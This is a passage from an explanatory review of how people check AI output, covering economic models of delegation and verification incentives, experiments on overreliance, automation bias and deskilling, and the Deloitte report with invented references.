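where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) is the cost of verifying. The worker then maximises b_W P − ℓ_W (1 − P) − C, where b_W is the benefit of success and ℓ_W the loss from failure. The institution's payoff has the same form, but with its own benefit and loss, and it counts only a fraction ξ of the worker's effort.

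In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The parameter ξ is 0.3. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Verification effort s reduces the worker's payoff by s and detects a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of errors, where α is the worker's verification ability. With an ability of 1, half the maximum effort detects 50% of errors and full effort detects 67%.

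Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5. The worker's payoff is then 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the institution's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.

| | Success | Cost to the worker | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.50 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegated, no verification | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, verification ability 0.3 | 71% | 0.69 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
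| Delegated, verification ability 1 | 80% | 1.19 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Delegating without verification lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 1.4 in expectation but saves 2.5 in effort. It is worth 26 more to the institution, which loses 2.6 and counts only 0.75 of the saved effort. In the model, the worker understands the risks perfectly and has no bias towards the AI, but their interests conflict with the institution's because most of the loss from failure falls on someone else.

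Whether the worker verifies depends on their ability, α. Detecting an error is worth 8, because redoing the task succeeds three times in four, which gives an expected gain of 10.5 (0.75 × 14), less 2.5 for redoing it. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, and effort s detects an error with probability φ(s), so the worker chooses s to maximise 0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s, or 2.8φ(s) − s. The first bit of effort adds 5.6α per unit to this total and subtracts 1 per unit. If α is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, that effort isn't worthwhile and the worker doesn't verify at all.

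A worker with an ability of 1 puts in 68% of the maximum effort and detects 58% of the AI's errors. The chance of success rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 80%, which is better than the worker or the AI could do alone. If this worker checked with maximum effort, the institution's payoff would rise from 8.5 to 9.0, while the worker's would fall by less than 0.1.

Delegation can still leave the institution worse off when workers do some verification. In this example, a worker with an ability of 0.3 verifies, but the institution's payoff is 6.3, down from 6.75 before AI. The institution breaks even at an ability of about 0.37. If it only asked whether its staff check the AI's work, it would miss the loss when a worker's ability is between 0.18 and 0.37.

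### Why behaviour can change abruptly

In the model, the worker's payoff is linear in d, so if delegating is worth even slightly more than working by hand, the worker does best to delegate everything. A tiny change in cost or ability can therefore switch the best choice between delegating everything and delegating nothing.

In this example, a worker with a verification ability of 0.1 never finds verification worthwhile. Delegating reduces the value this worker gets from success by 1.4. If the burden of doing the task by hand is 1.3, the worker does it by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the burden is 1.5, perhaps because the worker has become a little busier, the worker delegates everything and success drops to 65%. The institution's payoff falls from 7.1 to 4.9.

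A small increase in verification ability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour, and that change can hurt the institution. Suppose working by hand costs 1. A worker with a verification ability of 0.35 works by hand, but one with an ability of 0.36 delegates and puts 76% of the maximum effort into verifying. The institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.05, because the second worker is just good enough at verifying to prefer delegation but not good enough for the institution to benefit. Once a worker has switched to delegating, further increases in ability do help.

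A more accurate AI can leave an institution worse off. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who is poor at verifying its output, and for whom manual work subtracts 1 from the payoff, starts delegating without verifying. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70% and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2, although the worker's own payoff rises.

Verification effort does not jump at every threshold. In the earlier example, it rises smoothly from zero as ability passes 0.18. It can jump there too if the worker would find almost nothing with a little effort, for instance because they must first obtain the data and code. Huang and colleagues also add a penalty that grows as the worker relies more on AI. Some workers then delegate only part of their work, which makes the change more gradual, but the conflict of interest remains. A department would probably change more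 gradually than any one worker, since its staff would have different thresholds.

### Who gains and who loses

Workers in the model are never worse off by their own measure, because they can always choose not to use the AI. Institutions gain from staff who verify well but can lose from those who don't, even if they are good at the task itself.

In the paper's example, the institution wants a payoff of at least 6.4 from each worker. A slow worker, whose cost of doing the task by hand is 4, falls just short at 6.3 without AI but reaches 8.1 with AI and a verification ability of 1. The faster worker from the table, whose cost is 2.5, passes at 6.75 without AI but falls to 4.9 when delegating without verification. An institution that hired people for their speed may therefore have staff who are poorly suited to delegated work.

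The worker's payoff leaves out what happens if the institution notices work below its standard. A worker who expects to lose their job for falling below the standard has another reason to verify, or to go back to working by hand. The model covers a single task, so it can't show whether this threat would be enough.

There is little evidence yet on how common these losses are. Huang and colleagues fit their model to data on one clinician and 38 X-ray cases, and describe the exercise as an illustration. A case counted as a success only if all 14 diagnoses were right. The clinician alone succeeded in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the two together in 15. The estimate of the clinician's verification ability therefore depends on a one-case difference between the AI alone and the two together.

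### Correcting errors and doing many tasks

The benefit of delegation in the example depends heavily on the model's assumption that a worker who detects an AI error then succeeds at the usual rate of 75%. But tasks that an AI gets wrong may be harder than average for people too. If the worker with an ability of 1 succeeded on only half of them, correcting errors would be less rewarding and the worker would verify less. Overall success would be about 73% instead of 80%, and the institution's payoff would be 6.7, slightly below the 6.75 it had without AI.

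A person who has seen the AI's answer may also repeat its mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem called correlation neglect. People treat two sources as more independent than they are, for instance when both rely on the same study.

Reviewers can also make things worse by overruling a correct answer. The main model leaves out these false alarms, and Huang and colleagues removed the cases in which the clinician appeared to raise one (4.9% of the total) before fitting it. Including false alarms would make verification less valuable, especially with an accurate AI, because most outputs would be correct and a reviewer could spoil them.

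Considering each task separately can understate either the burden of checking or its value. An hour spent checking one estimate is unavailable for the next, and Huang and colleagues find that time limits can push workers from doing tasks themselves to delegating them without checking the results. But tasks can also share errors. If fifty subsidy estimates use the same faulty employment data, finding the fault once allows an analyst to correct all fifty.

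*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* models a long chain in which each step builds on the one before. If every step has a 2% chance of introducing a new error and checks catch 60% of inherited errors, about 3.3% of outputs will be wrong in the long run. Lowering one check's catch rate to 20% adds 1.3 percentage points to the error rate at that step. Lowering them all to 20% raises the long-run error rate to 9.3%, an increase of six points. People who decide about each check separately will therefore undervalue checking.

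### Wrong beliefs about accuracy

To apply the rule, users need the AI's error rate, which they often have to guess. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by the features of a task that matter for human performance. Different features may matter for an AI's performance, so a user who sees it solve a problem that is hard for people may expect too much of it on one that is easy for them.

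If the worker misjudges the AI's accuracy, both the worker and the institution can lose. Take the poor verifier whose manual work costs 1, and suppose the AI is 65% accurate but the worker believes it is 70% accurate. The worker expects delegation to raise their payoff from 3.5 to 3.8, but it lowers it to 3.1, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9. The worker is overrelying on the AI even by their own standards. Underestimating the AI causes less of this harm, but some workers then miss out on delegation that would have helped.

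Lijo's model suggests that trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. With the figures used above, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the time spent on uncaught errors is included. This assumes the reviewer still does some checking. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes about seven minutes.

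Lijo also ran a small test with an AI model as the reviewer. The model's instructions stated the cost of each lookup and of an uncaught error, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This supports the logic of the rule, but people may not follow stated costs so closely.

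Checking a sample can replace the guessed error rate with a measured one, but confirming a very low rate takes a large sample. If all 60 sampled outputs are correct, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but Lijo's threshold of 0.85% requires 352 correct outputs. *The Verification Tax* (2026) similarly concludes that as errors become rarer, auditors need more examples to test an AI's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Some checks are worth more than the simple rule implies because they also show how much checking future outputs need.

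### Pay and liability

An institution can try to make the worker care more about success by transferring some of its own benefit to the worker. If it transfers one unit for each success, a poor verifier whose manual work costs 1.45 goes back to doing the task by hand, and the institution's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3. But if manual work costs 2.5, the same worker keeps delegating without verification, and the institution's payoff falls to 4.25 because the transfer hasn't changed the worker's behavior. For a worker who can't verify at all to return to manual work, the worker's gap between success and failure would have to grow from 14 to more than 25, almost as large as the institution's own gap of 26.

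Paying workers for accurate results becomes a more expensive way to motivate checking as AI improves, because their effort changes the result less often. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output and can't be negative, keeping effort above a fixed level requires ever larger payments as AI errors become rarer. In a simple version of the model, a worker who exerts effort e detects a share e of the errors, at a cost of e²/2. To get half the maximum effort, an employer must pay 5 for each correct output when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time.

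Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a few outputs and paying a bonus to workers who correct them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the worker again makes half the maximum effort. The average bonus is only 0.25 per output, and it doesn't grow as the AI improves. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. It suits labelling images better than a one-off estimate of a wage subsidy, because an employer can prepare thousands of images with known answers.

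An employer that can observe verification could also reward it directly. In Huang and colleagues' model, paying 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the ability at which verification begins from 0.18 to 0.14 in the earlier example. But people may perform the checks that earn money without looking for errors. In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), targeted bonuses for independent work improved accuracy slightly, while flat bonuses reduced it and encouraged gaming.

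Some organisations might prefer a weaker AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who works less hard to find the best option as the AI gets better at finding it. In one version of their example, the person and the organisation want the same thing, and without AI the person always finds the best option. With an AI that finds it half the time and makes the final decision, the person halves their effort, and together they find it 75% of the time. The example assumes that effort falls very sharply as the AI improves. A better AI helps if effort falls only slightly.

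Legal liability could make workers pay for losses from errors. A worker who had to pay for the whole loss would apply the simple rule with the right numbers, and would still stop checking once errors became rare enough. That would be the right choice, so less checking isn't always a sign that incentives have failed. But few employees could pay for a badly designed €120 million subsidy. Insurance would protect them, but it would remove much of their reason to check unless the insurer could see whether they had checked.

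Holding the institution liable avoids part of this problem, since institutions can usually pay more. It also gives them a reason to set aside time for checking and to train people to do it, though they must still motivate their own staff. The law on this is unsettled in Europe. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in October 2025, according to a notice cited in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026).

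## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

In the previous section's models, a worker who lets an AI error through has usually weighed the effort of checking against the likely loss. Real people may also accept wrong answers because they misjudge the AI or because it never occurs to them to check. Researchers use several overlapping terms for this behaviour, not all of which imply that the person made a mistake.

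### Offloading, reliance, bias and surrender

Cognitive offloading means handing a limited part of a mental task to a tool while still thinking about the task. An economist who has an AI model multiply 20,000 by 38.2% is offloading. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term cognitive surrender for adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. An economist who asks the model what share of subsidised hires would not have happened otherwise, and copies down 38.2%, has surrendered that judgement. A third economist might read the model's two-sentence justification, find it sensible and move on. Her case is harder to classify because she did some thinking, but only about whether the answer sounded right.

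Reliance is any use of an AI output in a decision. Overreliance is accepting an output when checking or rejecting it would have given a better expected result. By this definition, someone who accepts a wrong answer from a well-tested tool has not overrelied, because accepting it still had the better expected result. But experimenters often count such cases as overreliance because they can observe wrong answers more easily than expected results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), for instance, uses the word for accepting AI suggestions even when they are incorrect.

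Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. Unlike overreliance, the term describes a habit, and it includes errors people make when the aid gives no advice. For example, a reviewer might fix the three mistakes that a checking tool flags and never look for a fourth. The reviewer has accepted only correct output, but this is still automation bias if they took the lack of other flags as proof that the rest was fine. It is also overreliance if looking for a fourth mistake was worth the effort.

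Automation bias and surrender can also occur separately. A doctor who reaches her own diagnosis, then wrongly changes it to match the AI's, may be showing automation bias, but if she thought it over first, she has not surrendered. Someone who copies a correct AI answer without reading it has surrendered without making an error.

### A tool that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, and a person accepts 1,000 of its answers without checking any. A researcher who looked only at the ten wrong answers would report that this person follows wrong advice 100% of the time.

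Never checking may still be the right policy. In the earlier example, a check that cost €20 was worth only €6 at 99% accuracy. If each error cost €10,000 instead of €1,000, the check would be worth €60, and never checking would be overreliance.

The reason a person trusts the tool also matters. Someone who never wondered about its accuracy gets the same results as someone who tested it, but is less likely to notice if a worse tool replaces it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

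### An assistant that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They had 1,372 participants in total, including those in a small online replication. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. The test's best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

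Participants with AI access could consult a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It always added a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

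| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third experiment, no bonus | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the assistant on only about half of the questions, so if it made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by roughly 27 percentage points on the questions where they consulted it.

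People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Some of this increase of about 12 points was justified, since the assistant raised accuracy across right and wrong answers together, but only by about five points, from about 46% to 51%. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident, although nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

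The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and 257 people unlimited time. On a question without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Time-limited people who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3% right when its answer was right, which more than made up for the effect of the time limit, and 12.1% right when its answer was wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They overruled the AI's wrong advice more than twice as often as the other participants did, and followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%). So they were better at telling good answers from bad ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they followed 58% of the wrong answers. They also scored 19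 points lower with a wrong assistant than with none, compared with 12 points lower for people without the bonus. These gaps are imprecise because each participant answered only one question without AI. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so we can't tell whether the bonus, the feedback or both helped.

Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor in the pooled data. Among people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its answer. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to overrule it and answer correctly.

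### System 3

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI system. They describe it as automated, data-driven and dynamic, in that it responds to its user.

In Shaw and Nave's theory, a question normally prompts an intuition, and a sense of conflict or doubt then triggers deliberation. AI, which they call System 3, can support this process. In offloading, the person keeps deliberating and uses the AI's answer as one input. In surrender, the person gets a fluent, confident answer before feeling any doubt, so they never start deliberating. In "autopilot", the person passes on the AI's output without even a brief intuition of their own.

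The experiments support the claim about behaviour better than the claim about a third system. Shaw and Nave inferred how people were thinking from their answers. When the AI was wrong, they classed following its answer as surrender and overruling it with the correct one as offloading. By this measure, 73% of cases across the three studies were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. A participant who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing would count as surrendering. The studies also had no group that received the same answers from a confident human or a printed answer sheet. People might follow those just as often, in which case the results would be about advice in general.

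### A bias or a saving of effort

Much of this behaviour is consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Most participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer. In the first experiment, someone who copied every answer from the assistant would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average person without it. With the bonus and feedback, people without AI scored 64%, so copying became a worse policy, and participants did less of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

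The effect of the time limit fits this explanation less well. A limit makes checking harder, so people should have followed more wrong advice, but the share they followed fell slightly, from 74.6% to 72.3%. The pooled analysis, which counts only successful corrections as offloading, found that people under time pressure corrected 6% of wrong answers, about 12 percentage points fewer than without it. They also more often replaced the AI's wrong answer with a wrong answer of their own. The limit seems to have made people worse at finding the right answer without making them much more willing to accept the assistant's.

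Skipping a check to save effort also gives people no reason to feel more confident, since they should be only as sure of the answer as they are of its source. The participants may have been very sure of the source, because chat assistants usually get well-known puzzles right and nobody had warned the participants about this one. Their confidence would then come from overestimating the assistant's accuracy, as people often do with AI.

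The findings of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) are harder to explain by effort alone, because participants in its five experiments could decline to answer, which takes almost no effort. With access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong, and they reported more confidence in their answers. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly themselves. Paying participants for accuracy partly reversed the effect, which suggests that they still had the ability to judge but were not using it.

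Together, the experiments suggest that people follow the AI to save effort, but that they overestimate how reliable it is. To show a bias in the strict sense, researchers would need to tell people the AI's true error rate and find that they still follow the AI more than is in their interest. The third experiment comes close by giving participants feedback, but they had only seven questions in which to learn from it.

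These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Shaw and Nave chose puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and had the assistant give exactly that answer. An AI error that clashes with intuition might be easier to spot, while an error in a long technical report might be harder. A $0.20 bonus is also a weak incentive compared with a professional reputation. The assistant was also wrong far more often than a current AI model would be on such puzzles. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, an assistant that errs half the time leaves 40 accepted errors in every 100 consultations, and one that errs 1% of the time leaves fewer than one. The experiments show what people do when an error occurs, but not how often errors will occur. Rarer errors may also make people less alert, which would raise the 80%.

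### Office workers and doctors

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collecting 936 examples of how they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. Participants said their effort had shifted towards verifying information, fitting AI responses into their work and overseeing the task. This matches the laboratory finding about trust, but it relies on people's own accounts of how hard they thought, and someone who has stopped checking may not remember the checks they skipped. The survey also can't show whether trust reduces thinking or people trust AI most on tasks that need little thought.

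Noticing an error doesn't always make people start checking. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one participant who was stuck on a problem turned to another AI model, which concisely explained what was wrong. The student got an answer they had not been able to work out alone. The study found that once students stopped evaluating the AI's output, they came to rely on it more.

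Wrong advice affects even doctors, who have professional training and a strong reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted significant errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

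The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. Physicians given flawed recommendations lost the help that good recommendations would have provided, and some were also misled despite 20 hours of training. The trial therefore does not show whether they did worse than they would have done alone.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As in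 the physician trial, the suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024 the Australian government's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system for people who must meet conditions to receive welfare payments. Deloitte's report cost A$439,000 and cited books and articles that do not exist. Correspondence the government later released shows how the errors got past several rounds of review.

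The errors entered near the end of the work. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team had supplied a full list of sources. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against source materials, and they reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. The firm's wider controls didn't catch the rest. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

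The client also looked at the references. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues", which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has published. Nine were broken links in footnotes and three concerned page numbers. None concerned an invented work. A footnote to a book that doesn't exist can look normal, so it is harder to notice than a link that fails when clicked. The department accepted the report and put it on its website.

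Chris Rudge, an outside reader who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the problem and told journalists that the report was full of fabricated references, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist emailed several examples to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which also released the email. One was a book that the report cited on five pages and attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had never written it. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a judge and to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

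Once officials knew what to look for, they checked the references line by line and marked dozens for review, with problems ranging from wrong dates to works they could not find. Looking up a title takes a minute or two, so this check was probably well within the budget of an A$439,000 report. Deloitte's team had the training and the source list, and the department had someone clicking on links, so either could have done it. Each may have assumed that the other already had, but the correspondence doesn't establish this, or whether the reviewers trusted the AI or were simply short of time.

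Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, but Rudge was more doubtful. He said that the new version replaced each false reference with five or more real ones, according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*. This suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on a particular source. If he is right, checking only that each reference existed would have missed this more serious problem. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, roughly a fifth of the price, and published a further corrected version in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

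This is one case, and it became public because someone caught it. It can't show how often invented references reach governments or how often reviewers stop them.

### Changing the interface

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, some required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, and others made them wait for its suggestion. People overrelied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary explanations of its advice. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which makes such designs hard to get people to adopt.

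The content of a prompt also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts for people reviewing an AI's plan and draft in a writing task. People missed the fewest errors with a prompt about assumptions and the most with a "what if" prompt. The difference was small, and no other pair of prompts differed reliably.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reviews earlier experiments in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong suggestions only when checking became easier or more worthwhile than trusting. In the wage-subsidy case, a link to the table that contains the 38.2% would probably help more than another paragraph defending the figure. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested explanation formats on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step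 reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

Another approach is to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. The trial does not show whether these physicians thought more carefully or simply followed the light. If they followed it, they could accept any error that all three rating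 models missed.

Prompting people to check AI answers can take more time than it is worth, even when it helps them catch errors. Suppose a prompt adds 30 seconds to each of 1,000 outputs and raises the share of errors that people catch from 20% to 42%, the same improvement as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. At €60 an hour, the added time costs about €500. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people catch 22 more errors, at about €23 each. If it is right 99% of the time, they catch about two more, at €227 each. If the prompt also makes them reject just 1% more of the correct answers, they will lose about ten correct answers for those two errors. Showing the prompt only on risky outputs would avoid most of these losses, but users might then take its absence as a sign that an answer is safe.

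## How using AI affects the ability to check

Reminding people to check an AI's answer helps only if they can find the error. Several experiments have found that people do worse on their own after using AI, which suggests that using AI may also make them less able to check its answers. Reports of these results often group three different effects under the term "deskilling".

### Lost skills, missing skills and reduced effort

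Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An economist is deskilled if she used to notice when an estimate ignored jobs lost at competing firms, but no longer does after two years of reading AI agents' reports. A graduate who joins the same office and never learns to notice the omission is not deskilled, because he never had the skill. A third colleague could still find the omission, but is used to instant answers and doesn't look very hard when the AI goes offline.

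In this invented example, each of them reviews reports with planted errors, without AI. The table gives the share of errors they find.

| | Before using AI | The day AI goes offline | A week later | Similar people who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | 70% | 55% | 55% | 70% |
| Never acquired the skill | 30% | 35% | 35% | 60% |
| Making less effort for a while | 70% | 55% | 70% | 70% |

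A test on the day the AI goes offline can't show whether an economist has lost the skill of checking or just isn't trying, because either could lead them to find only 55% of the errors. To identify deskilling, researchers would need to test skilled people before they use AI, randomly assign some of them to keep working without it, and test everyone again some time after withdrawing it from the rest.

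A before-and-after comparison would also miss the graduate's problem, because his score rises. Researchers would have to assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI, then give both groups new problems to solve alone. To distinguish reduced effort from lost skill, they could repeat the test after a break, pay people for correct answers, and record how often they skip or rush. People who still have the skill should recover, but trying harder won't be enough for those who have lost it.

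### Just after the AI is withdrawn

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants in the United States, on how people perform minutes after losing AI assistance. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone.

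| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members.

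The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems to solve alone at the start and basing exclusions on those. The gap in solve rates shrank to six percentage points. The difference in skip rates, 10% versus 7%, was not statistically significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is not randomised. The 37 people who had the AI and never used it solved 89%, although they had practised unaided like the control group. They were probably better at fractions or more interested in them, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. Similar differences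 could explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers.

Deskilling is a poor explanation for these results, because adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI group may have missed useful practice, since the control group solved every problem themselves and saw the correct solution after each mistake. The AI group may also have tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. The extra skipping fits this explanation, but participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. The experiments also didn't test people again later, so they don't show whether people recovered.

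*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study at the MIT Media Lab, measured checking directly by asking people whether news items were real or fake. Over four weeks, 67 people completed three sessions. In each session, they judged four headlines with pictures, discussed the same four with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misclassified.

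Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items discussed. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall from before the study started, but both measurements came just after people had used the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant.

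The fall appeared mainly after people used the chatbot, which is weak evidence that they were tired or making less effort rather than losing a skill. The 95% confidence interval for the change at the start of sessions runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a lasting decline of the same size is still possible. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, and such a group might have become bored and careless too.

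Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more willing to call things real, they should have got more of the real items right. They seem instead to have become worse at telling real from fake, at least soon after the chatbot had helped them. Roughly a quarter of them felt they were getting better, according to MIT News, so people may not notice such a decline in themselves.

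### Experts who work with AI for months

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI models can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, and looked only at procedures performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

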